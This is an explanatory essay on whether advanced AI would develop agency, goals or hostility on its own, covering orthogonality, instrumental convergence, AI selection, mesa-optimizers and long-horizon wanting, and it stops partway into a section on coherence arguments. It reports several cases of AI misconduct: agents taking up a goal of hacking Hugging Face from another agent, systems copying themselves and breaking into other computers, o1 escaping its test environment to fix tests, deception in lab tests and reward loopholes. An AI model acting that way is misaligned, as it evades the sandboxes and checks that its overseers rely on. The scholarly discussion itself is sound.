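# Would advanced AI develop agency and hostility on its own, and could it choose to become less capable?

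## Intelligence, agency, goals and hostility told apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do things that require intelligence when people do them. As these machines have improved, two claims about how they might behave have drawn attention. The first is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would develop a will of its own and turn against people simply because it is intelligent. The second, much less familiar, is that a very capable machine might deliberately give up some of its ability because a simpler machine would do its task better. Both claims are inferences from a system's high capability to what it would do without instructions, though their conclusions are opposite.

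To judge whether advanced AI would develop agency and hostility on its own, we need to distinguish four things that people ordinarily conflate: how capable a system is, whether it pursues goals, what those goals are, and whether they include harming people. These occur together in humans, but in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warned against assuming the same of machines. He argued that human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, and that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about food, injury or reputation.

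### Capability and agency

Capability means how well a system can do a range of tasks, whatever its goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a similar sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Agency, which comes in degrees, means choosing actions across varied situations because of their expected effect on some outcome.

The key word in that definition is "because". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world in another way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and blocks the water is not an agent, since it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability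 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these two figures swap. If the mouse learns of the change and starts heading left, the cheese was the reason for its choice. If it learns of the change and still heads right, its earlier choice suited the cheese's location only by chance, as the rock's shape suited the pipe.

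Having an ability and using it can also come apart. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the gap in language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots. They gave each model simulated blocks of unknown height and asked for the tallest possible two-block tower. Every measurement was noisy, so a good estimate took several. From each model's accuracy when measuring was its only job, the researchers worked out how well it would do if it used its full skill, and then calculated:

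goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose random stacking gives towers of 15 centimeters, full use of the model's skill would give 17, and its towers average 16. Its score is then one half. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The score measures how much of its skill a model uses rather than how much skill it has, so a weak model that uses all its skill scores higher than a strong one that uses only part. The experimenters set the goal, so the score doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own.

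Outside this literature, people use the term "agent" more loosely. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies the term to systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its rival Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Neither description requires the machine to form its own aims.

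### Goals, hostility and spontaneity

A final goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but most people do because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Hostility means aiming to harm people, not harming them as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A goal or trait is spontaneous if it arises without a designer, trainer or user asking for it.

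*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) mentions an incident that does not fit neatly under that last definition. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. Each of the hundreds was following an instruction, but no person had issued it, so the goal looks spontaneous for the group as a whole. Explaining the goal requires examining the agent that sent it.

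### Four systems compared

A thermostat switches the heating on and off to reach a set temperature. Levine puts it at the bottom of a scale of agency that runs up through chess programs to human beings, then imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It would keep the air conditioner running even as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude from the same thought experiment that a thermostat is not an agent, but that a thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the air conditioner. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also places the thermostat below the threshold for agency, because it only compares a temperature with a number. These accounts differ on where to draw the line, but none gives the thermostat more than a trace of agency. Its only goal, the set temperature, comes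 from whoever turned the dial.

A chess engine's final goal is checkmate, and taking the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung) gives taking the queen as an example of a goal that helps people understand such a program's play. The engineers asked for wins, not for the capture of this particular queen. Planning ordinarily produces instrumental goals that nobody specified, so finding one is not a sign that the program is developing a will of its own. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) points out that AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and came up with entirely novel moves. Its agency is still limited to the game, however, and beating an opponent harms nobody.

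A chatbot that answers one question and then stops is nearly the reverse case, with very wide capability and little agency. Dung scores systems on five scales: pursuit of goals, activity without prompting, direct effect on the world, planning, and acting for reasons. ChatGPT, in its basic form, scores low on two of them. It begins only when somebody sends it a prompt, and it produces only text, which a person must then act on. The goal of answering comes from the user and ends with the reply. Dung does attribute one standing goal to such models, accurate text prediction, arguing that this is the best way to predict what they do. But their makers trained them for that goal, so it did not arise spontaneously either.

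A developer can turn the same model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser and a means of payment, and adding a simple program that feeds the result of each step back to it. Chai and Railton imagine asking such a system for a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it looks up showtimes, reads reviews, considers what it knows of the user's taste and buys a seat. The user still sets the final goal, but the system now sets the instrumental goals. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. The agent differs from the chatbot mostly in the equipment around the model, and the model itself need not have learned anything new. Agency can therefore increase greatly while the underlying intelligence stays the same, and in this case it increased because somebody attached the tools.

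These verdicts all depend on inferring goals from behavior, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can do so objectively. If every path leads the mouse to the same result, aimless wandering and perfect pursuit look alike. Even a mouse that heads straight for the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. Levine shows mathematically that, without further assumptions, the same behavior fits many different pairings of a goal with a picture of the world. This makes it seriously difficult to state a system's exact goal. It matters less for rough comparisons, since the rewired thermostat fails its test however precisely we describe its target temperature.

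### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and that skill doesn't determine what the goal is. So even a brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi forever.

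Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, spells out what a critic would have to believe. There would have to be some goal that no efficient system could pursue, so that even a highly motivated human society, with a million years and huge resources, would fail to build one that did. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals are too complicated for any working system to store or consult. Others refer to the system's own intelligence: an agent whose final goal is to be less efficient will not stay efficient for long. (The claim that a capable system might shed abilities does not depend on so odd a goal, because the system would shed them as a means to its task.)

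Critics have argued that greater intelligence would make a machine moral. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, responds to two such arguments. The first holds that moral reasoning draws on the same faculties as other reasoning, so a machine that surpassed people at everything else would also surpass them at ethics and would see that a trivial goal was not worth pursuing. Dung accepts that the machine might excel at ethics but denies that it would therefore give up its goal, since it has no motive to revise that goal unless doing so serves the goal it already has. The second argument combines three positions in moral philosophy: there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent mind could know them, and nobody can sincerely judge an act right without some motivation to do it. Together they seem to guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be moral. Dung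 replies that the third position only settles what counts as a sincere moral judgment. A machine that said "killing is wrong" and kept killing would not be judging sincerely, but it would be no less dangerous.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from goals. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what a creature learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence has values built in. This is plausible for animals, but it applies less easily to machines trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a numerical reward. Dung observes that engineers can set almost any reward and get a system that is good at collecting it, such as game-playing programs that found a loophole and moved in circles to pile up points.

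Dung's replies establish that a highly intelligent machine with bad goals is possible, but not how likely one is. Bostrom himself says the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. If moral and general learning tend to develop together, as Railton has suggested elsewhere, most intelligent systems might turn out decent, and the thesis would still be true.

Writers on AI risk usually, and rightly, cite the orthogonality thesis as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. It is an equally good reason to doubt that intelligence produces malice. Armstrong's most cautious version says that high intelligence puts very little constraint on final goals. If so, a system's intelligence is no more evidence that it hates people than that it loves them. The objections to the thesis do not support the case for malice either. The moral objections, if sound,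 would tie intelligence to good goals, and the evolutionary one ties values to what an organism needs. The thesis also does not imply that an intelligent system has any goals. It is about agents, and Armstrong notes that he has to assume his AI has goals before the argument can begin. A highly capable system that pursues nothing beyond the question in front of it is compatible with orthogonality.

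### Harm without hostility

The best-known illustration in this field is the paperclip maximizer, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a 2003 article by Bostrom. A superintelligent machine has the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people. It kills people without hostility, because they contain atoms it can use, just as rocks do.

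A hostile system would go out of its way to do harm and would look for new means if the old ones failed, whereas an indifferent system would do harm when it was easy or when people were in the way, and would stop when the harm no longer served its goal. An intermediate case is a machine that might set out to disable people because they could switch it off. This counts as hostility because the machine would be aiming at harm, even though the harm would be an instrumental goal, meaning a step toward some other goal. The case gets serious attention because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, serve almost any final goal.

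### Agents by design

Companies now build AI agents on purpose, so the old question of whether AI would develop agency on its own is partly out of date. In November 2026, Miley's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* described a coming wave of autonomous agents for small and large companies, and Constantin's *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* reported that firms could now run their own agents inside ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, also from 2026, describes how the Japanese company Rakuten builds custom agents for teams across its business.

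Whether agency could appear in a system that nobody designed to have it is still worth asking. But agents are already on sale, so it is more pressing to ask which goals they develop that nobody requested. Chai and Railton say that people still specify most of the end goals and leave the sub-goals and plans to the machine, so unrequested instrumental goals are certain to occur, and most will be as harmless as capturing a queen in chess. An unrequested final goal would be more worrying, and watching for bad behavior may not reveal it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that as systems become more capable, good conduct becomes weaker evidence of good goals, because good conduct may also be useful to a system with quite different goals.

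## Arguments that intelligence does not bring agency with it

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether an intelligent system would have any goals. Several writers have argued that intelligence alone would not give it goals. Their arguments draw on evolutionary biology, the philosophy of action, engineering practice and laboratory test results. Writing out the premises of each argument shows where it can be challenged.

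### The evolutionary argument

Fictional machines that seize power tend to be ambitious and afraid of death, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew to save itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long objected that such stories project the temperament of a domineering man onto intelligence as such. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the learning methods behind modern AI, gave the biological version of this objection in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It goes as follows:

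1. In animals, the drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection. Intelligence serves these drives but does not create them.
2. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
3. Nothing else would give an AI system these drives unless people put them there.
4. Therefore an AI system will not have drives to survive and dominate unless people put them there.

Zador and LeCun compare intelligence with horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. They also cite Asian elephants, a clever species in which females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. The males are presumably no more intelligent than the females, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone explains it better.

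They do not state the third premise, though the conclusion depends on it. If instrumental convergence holds, that premise is false, since a system might try to keep running simply because doing so helped with its task. But most of the debate has been about the second premise.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition, which has three conditions: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. These conditions do not require genes or living things. AI models differ from one another, companies keep and copy the features of successful ones, and the market eliminates the rest. Hendrycks argues that evolution usually favors the selfish, so competition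 among companies and armies will favor AI agents that deceive people and gain power.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and his colleagues use "selfish" very broadly, for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. The word would then cover an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, or a system that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Neither system would have to care about itself to do this. Selection for "selfishness" in this sense would be bad for people, but it would not show that AI systems had acquired a drive to survive.

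*The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, gives the fullest answer to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and deny that we can infer from this which traits will spread. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and people usually kill a dog that attacks them or stop it from breeding, so selection has favored meekness in most breeds. Selection typically produces selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses what reproduces. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting from a broad definition of selection, which includes dog breeding, and drawing a conclusion that follows only from a narrow one, which is limited to blind selection.

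Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and what to release. GPT-5 did not come from competition among slightly altered copies that GPT-4 made of itself. If AI systems began making varied copies of themselves without supervision, they would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich would then share Hendrycks's fears.

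Boudry and Friederich think commercial competition still leaves AI's breeders a choice. They cite aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could go wrong in countless ways. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than they understand the inside of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but they also report that breeders' potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous. They acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems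 to be lethal.

In 2026 the debate turned to whether the breeders will stay in control. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich's, but Müller and his colleagues find the comparison with farm animals falsely reassuring. Their main reason, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), is that breeders selected for traits like the taste of milk, which left human control intact, whereas developers select for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

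Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that these programs now easily beat grandmasters but are no harder to control. The example proves little, because a chess program gets better only at chess. Müller and his colleagues are worried about abilities that could affect control, such as writing software or working out what an evaluator is looking for. Boudry makes a stronger argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite themselves over many generations. Müller and his colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that each agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its score in coding tests that people wrote.

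*Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior, and that behavioral tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and broke into other computers to do it. The paper acknowledges that evolution did not produce this ability. The ability still removes one obstacle to a feral population, which would need to copy itself, but the copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences.

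Boudry himself expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to wipe them out would favor the ones hardest to kill, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. Both sides now accept that blind selection could produce dangerous drives and that it has not yet done so in the AI systems people use, but they disagree about how close this is to happening.

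### The argument from productive desires

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue against a scenario in which a program with a narrow job gets better at processing information until it becomes an agent that can act in all sorts of situations. Bostrom had written that agent-like behavior might "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search processes. Jebari and Lundborg argue that it could not emerge from within the program.

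They start from the standard philosophical theory of action, which holds that an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires like destinations, so better beliefs do not give a machine desires. They define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring something about, so a machine can have a desire without feeling anything.

A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behavior across diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is fairly productive. Together with the belief that there is lettuce nearby, it produces the more specific desire to eat that lettuce, and in other surroundings it would produce other desires. The chess program AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position is much less productive. Jebari and Lundborg note that this is not even a desire to win chess matches. A system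 that wanted to win matches, and knew enough about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it.

Their argument has the following steps:

1. An agent can act across many kinds of situation only if it has productive desires.
2. A new desire must come either from a desire the agent already has or from an outside influence.
3. An unproductive desire cannot give rise to a more productive one.
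4. Therefore a system that has only unproductive desires cannot turn itself into a general agent, however intelligent it becomes.

The second step depends on the difference between learning facts and acquiring aims. Looking out of the window can correct a belief about whether it is raining, but it can't by itself make anyone want rain. Jebari and Lundborg illustrate the third step with a chess move. AlphaZero, which desires a winning position, can derive from that a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. The new desire is narrower, and the desire for a winning position could not be derived from it.

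They discuss an objection they credit to Linda Linsefors. An automatic lawn mower may learn that sticks get in its way, and then that the sticks come from a certain tree. This gives it a reason to remove the tree, which goes far beyond its narrow job of mowing. They answer that the objection attributes too much to the mower. A robot vacuum cleaner looks as if it were trying to clean the room, but its actual instruction may be something like "on hitting an object, turn by a random angle", and no amount of knowledge about rooms would extend that instruction.

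Jebari and Lundborg respond similarly to an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer scores points when a character in a maze rescues sheep, and learns to keep the character away from a wolf. Tegmark sees a desire for self-preservation in this, while Jebari and Lundborg see a memorized series of left, right, up and down moves that would be useless against a different predator. They may well be right about a program trained in one maze, but a program trained in thousands of mazes with many predators might avoid new predators too.

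These replies make the argument harder to refute but less informative. Whenever a machine's aim led to unexpectedly wide activity, Jebari and Lundborg could say that the aim had been productive all along. They allow for this in their example of "Iron Ore AI", a seemingly narrow system that wants to make pig iron from ore. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under people's houses and starts planning to remove the houses. Its desire was broad from the start, but this didn't show until the system learned more. The argument can reassure us about a given system only if we know how productive its desires already are, and as Levine showed, behavior alone does not determine what a system's goals are.

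Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion does not apply to training, because they say that an outside influence can give a system more productive desires. They count natural selection as one such influence, a kind of "programmer" for animals, though they expect evolution to be a slow way of making general agents unless researchers guide it. AI training is both external and guided. An algorithm alters the model's parameters according to a score that engineers chose, whatever the model was disposed to do before. AlphaZero's desires stayed narrow because its training rewarded only winning board games. A company that rewards a model for completing thousands of different tasks, from fixing software to booking travel, may instead instill a very productive desire, something like a desire to complete whatever task the user describes.

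Jebari and Lundborg thought that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build one. Their argument still counts against the idea that a chess program could develop goals about the wider world on its own, but many companies now want general agents, and today's agents are built deliberately.

### AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, begins with how people build and use AI. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and delivers the result. One of the services could be the development of new services, so the collection could come to cover almost any task without containing a single agent that pursued aims of its own. Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January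 2026, explains why he thinks that AI does not develop such aims by default. Together the two works give this argument:

1. By default, a system has basic drives of its own only if the process that shaped it selected for them.
2. Machine learning selects for performance on tasks, not for a system's own survival.
3. People can carry out very large projects by dividing the work among AI systems with limited roles.
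4. Therefore very capable AI need not take the form of an agent with its own goals.

An animal that dies young leaves no descendants, so animals' abilities all evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters bit by bit to reduce errors, and even a useless intermediate version helps to show which way to adjust them next. Developers can copy the finished model, stop it and restart it without losing anything. In what engineers call fleet learning, many copies of a system pool their experience and all receive the same update, so knowledge can persist even if no individual copy does. Drexler also observes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play.

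Suppose a city divides the work of building a bridge this way. Some models draft rival plans, and others estimate the costs and look for weaknesses. City officials choose a plan or ask for revisions. Other models then order the steel and schedule the crews within a fixed budget, while still others compare progress with the plan. Drexler calls this a structured agency architecture and notes that large human organizations already work this way. He would limit each system's authority and resources but not its intelligence, because he thinks a smarter system would do better in every role.

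Drexler himself raises an objection to the claim about training. Language models learn from text by people, who did evolve, and who often write about staying alive, gaining power and deceiving rivals. A model can learn these patterns and act on them when its situation brings them out. Drexler responds by separating "foundational" drives, around which a whole organism is built, from "contingent" agency, which comes from particular training methods, designs or uses. He considers contingent agency a real risk, but one that developers can reduce by changing the conditions that produce it.

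Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), goes further and says that models show only the appearance of deception. A moth with misleading wing markings has no conscious intention to deceive, but its genes spread if the trick works. A deployed language model gains no comparable benefit from fooling anyone. This is a good reason not to credit the model with an evolved interest in its own survival, but not to deny it agency, since a system could choose actions for their expected effects without any stake in reproducing. Any harm to the people it misled would also be the same whether the deception was real or only apparent.

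Drexler argues that the burden of proof favors him. Someone who thinks that intelligence inevitably brings dangerous agency must show it for every sufficiently capable system, whereas he needs only one workable design without it. He is right about what is possible, but the other side has the advantage on safety, since a thousand well-bounded systems would not prevent one careless developer from building a dangerous agent. Economic pressure may also push people toward agents where services would do. Drexler says that his architecture reduces risk without eliminating it.

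Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun, has proposed a more restrictive design than Drexler's. Drexler would have some models carry out tasks within set limits, while Bengio and his colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. They are also more worried than Drexler about where current methods lead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that agents are inherently selected for self-preservation, and that training AI to imitate people may reproduce or amplify human faults.

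The Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what causes what, and an inference machine would use these theories to answer questions. Given data about patients, for instance, the world model might produce several explanations of a fever. A doctor could ask how likely a certain drug was to bring the fever down, and the inference machine would give a probability. The system would not aim to cure the patient or to persuade the doctor to use the drug. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail around AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the action would do serious harm, and other software could block the action if the chance was too high.

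However, a Scientist AI could become part of an agent, as a chatbot can, if a user or a short program kept asking it which action would earn the most money and carrying out the answers. This does not refute the claim that intelligence can exist without agency, because the agency would come from the loop of asking and acting around the AI. But the design protects people only while they use it as intended.

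Training a system to make predictions might also turn it into an agent. Suppose that engineers reward a system whenever its forecasts come true. If it announces that a bank is about to fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast correct. Training could then favor self-fulfilling forecasts, and a system that chose its forecasts for their effects would have become an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes ways to guard against agency emerging unexpectedly, so Bengio and his colleagues do not assume that a non-agentic design will stay non-agentic without further precautions. Their proposal is a research plan, and its success would have to be shown in a working system.

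### The argument from a missing process

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is skeptical of the whole discussion. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, treats the idea of a machine with general intelligence as an illusion that distracts policymakers. One of his arguments concerns tests in which AI models have misbehaved, for example by deceiving people. He holds that no known process leads from such behavior to machines that set their own goals. The reasoning comes to this:

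1. Models misbehave in laboratory tests while working on goals that people have given them, through training or instructions.
2. This would be evidence of machines with a will of their own only if some process could turn the one into the other.
3. Nobody has identified such a process.
4. Therefore the tests give no good reason to expect machines that set their own goals.

A model that cheats to finish an assignment has found a bad way of doing what somebody asked. Many such cases don't show that it will eventually decide to do something else, though people often make that inference.

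Still, the argument depends on what it means for a machine to set its own goals. If it means having goals that nothing outside the machine has caused, then no machine will ever do it, but neither do people, whose goals come from evolution, upbringing and circumstances. If it means pursuing final goals that no designer, trainer or user asked for, then training could be the missing process. Engineers reward behavior, and more than one goal can produce the same behavior, so a model may learn a different goal from the one they intended. This mechanism is conceivable, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens and how often.

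A defender of Mueller could reply that a mechanism can be conceivable without being known, and that policymakers should not act on every possibility. Müller and colleagues argue instead that governments should not wait for scientific certainty when the possible damage includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects that such precaution can itself do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power kept people burning deadlier fuels. This part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, so the absence of a known mechanism cannot settle it.

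Mueller's argument also sets a stricter standard for agency than an AI system must meet to be dangerous. Hundreds of agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, and none of them needed to invent it. Even if every final goal originates with a person, a system can still choose means that the person would never have approved.

### From possible to likely

Together these arguments make a strong case that intelligence does not logically require agency. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but has no goals outside the game, and nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a far more general system that only answers questions. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine must develop a will of its own needs a further premise about how the machine was made.

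Even if intelligence does not require agency, agency could still be common among advanced AI systems. A car engine can run on a test bench, but nearly all car engines end up in cars. How likely agency is depends on what developers reward in training, what customers will pay for and whether AI systems ever reproduce outside human control.

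## How agency could arise without being designed

A developer who wants only a good translator or planner might end up with an agent anyway. Training on long and varied tasks might favor models that pursue goals. A system might also come to act more like an agent by making its preferences more consistent to avoid choices that leave it worse off. If customers keep preferring AI that acts to AI that only advises, tools might gradually become agents.

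### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out the standard version of the idea that agency could arise by accident. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it.

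Machine learning always involves at least one optimizer, the training algorithm, which searches for parameter settings that score well. The model it finds usually isn't an optimizer itself. A network that labels photographs makes few errors because training adjusted it that way, and it does not search for ways to make fewer. But training could also produce a model that does its own searching, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer.

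Whether training finds such a model depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a model doesn't need to search. Chess has far too many positions for simple rules to be enough, and engineers built the best programs to search ahead through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues think a network without built-in search would probably have to learn something similar to play well.

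They support this with a simple mathematical model, which measures optimization in bits. One bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Training has a budget of P bits to prepare a system for N situations, each of which needs a completely different strategy. It can spend bits on ready-made responses, but it must divide these among all N situations. It can also spend bits on making the system able to search. Search ability worth x bits costs f(x) bits of training, and the system can use all of it in every situation. The total for each situation is therefore:

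(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose that the budget is 1,000 bits and that each bit of search ability costs 20. Training can then afford at most 50 bits of search ability, and the totals come out as follows:

| Search ability (x) | Total per situation if N = 10 | Total per situation if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100 | 10 |
| 25 bits | 75 | 30 |
| 50 bits | 50 | 50 |

In this example, training works best with 10 situations if it gives the system no search ability, and with 100 if it is devoted entirely to search. The best choice changes at 20 situations.

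Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model relies on questionable assumptions. The least realistic is that the situations have nothing in common. A system that can book a train can already do most of what booking a bus requires, so a thousand errands may require only a few dozen strategies.

Hubinger and colleagues' other reason for expecting learned optimizers is that training tends to favor simple solutions. A list of every turn in a long maze is long, while a program that can solve any maze may be short. Training might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it only used one maze. A penalty on running time would instead favor stored responses, because using them is faster than searching. They suggest that narrow tasks would also make learned optimizers less likely, which is a point in favor of Drexler's collection of services.

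Nobody chooses a learned optimizer's goal directly, so training may produce the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. It could learn to seek either doors or red things and score the same. If the programmers then put it in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, a program that had learned to seek red would use all its skill at mazes to reach the red objects, a goal that nobody had given it.

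Evolution is a partial precedent. It selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but produced people who care about many other things and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this only as an evocative analogy. The example shows that a selection process can produce creatures with goals that differ from what it selected for, but not that AI training is likely to do the same.

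The 2019 paper was deliberately theoretical and stated that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimizers. It assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent goal, but conceded that a system might search without such a goal or have one without searching. It defined learned optimizers by their inner workings, so researchers cannot establish from behavior alone that a model is one.

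### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, proposes a definition of wanting based on behavior rather than inner workings. An AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals.

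Long projects go wrong in ways that nobody can list beforehand. A company building a factory may run into a late shipment, a new regulation and a cracked foundation. If its manager switched projects after each setback, the factory would never open. A system that finishes such projects must keep returning to the same target, and that is all Soares means by wanting. He therefore calls the connection between finishing long projects and wanting almost a tautology. He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the system's trainers intended.

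When Soares wrote this, language models were bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. He regarded these as more or less the same fact. Models have since become much better at long tasks, as Levine's figure of sixteen hours shows. If Soares is right, they should also have become more persistent.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's essay that this sort of wanting may be harmless. If a model gives good advice on getting X whenever someone asks for X, they can change what it "wants" by asking for Y. Warnings about AI usually concern goals that people cannot change or test. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "want".

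Soares argued elsewhere that nobody can fully plan a long project in advance. A plan for a series of biology experiments, for example, would need a branch for every possible result. One commenter replied that a user can ask for the best next step after each result. Something must still keep the goal the same from one step to the next, but it could be the user's written instruction rather than anything in the model. The difference matters a great deal for safety because a person can rewrite an instruction.

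Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans far ahead but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. So a system can plan far ahead without being persistent in the wider world. But a model that writes software for hours meets obstacles outside its assignment, such as a missing file or a broken server, and its training may reward it for getting past them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model persisted beyond the bounds of its task, though its goal still came from its testers.

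Persistence also does not have to override everything else. According to a later review of the essay, an AI could want to finish a long job and also want to act with integrity, just as people can. If its desire to act with integrity were strong enough, the AI would follow that desire whenever the two conflicted.

### Money pumps and consistency

Coherence arguments are based on consistency rather than training. According to these arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and a very intelligent agent would not let this happen.

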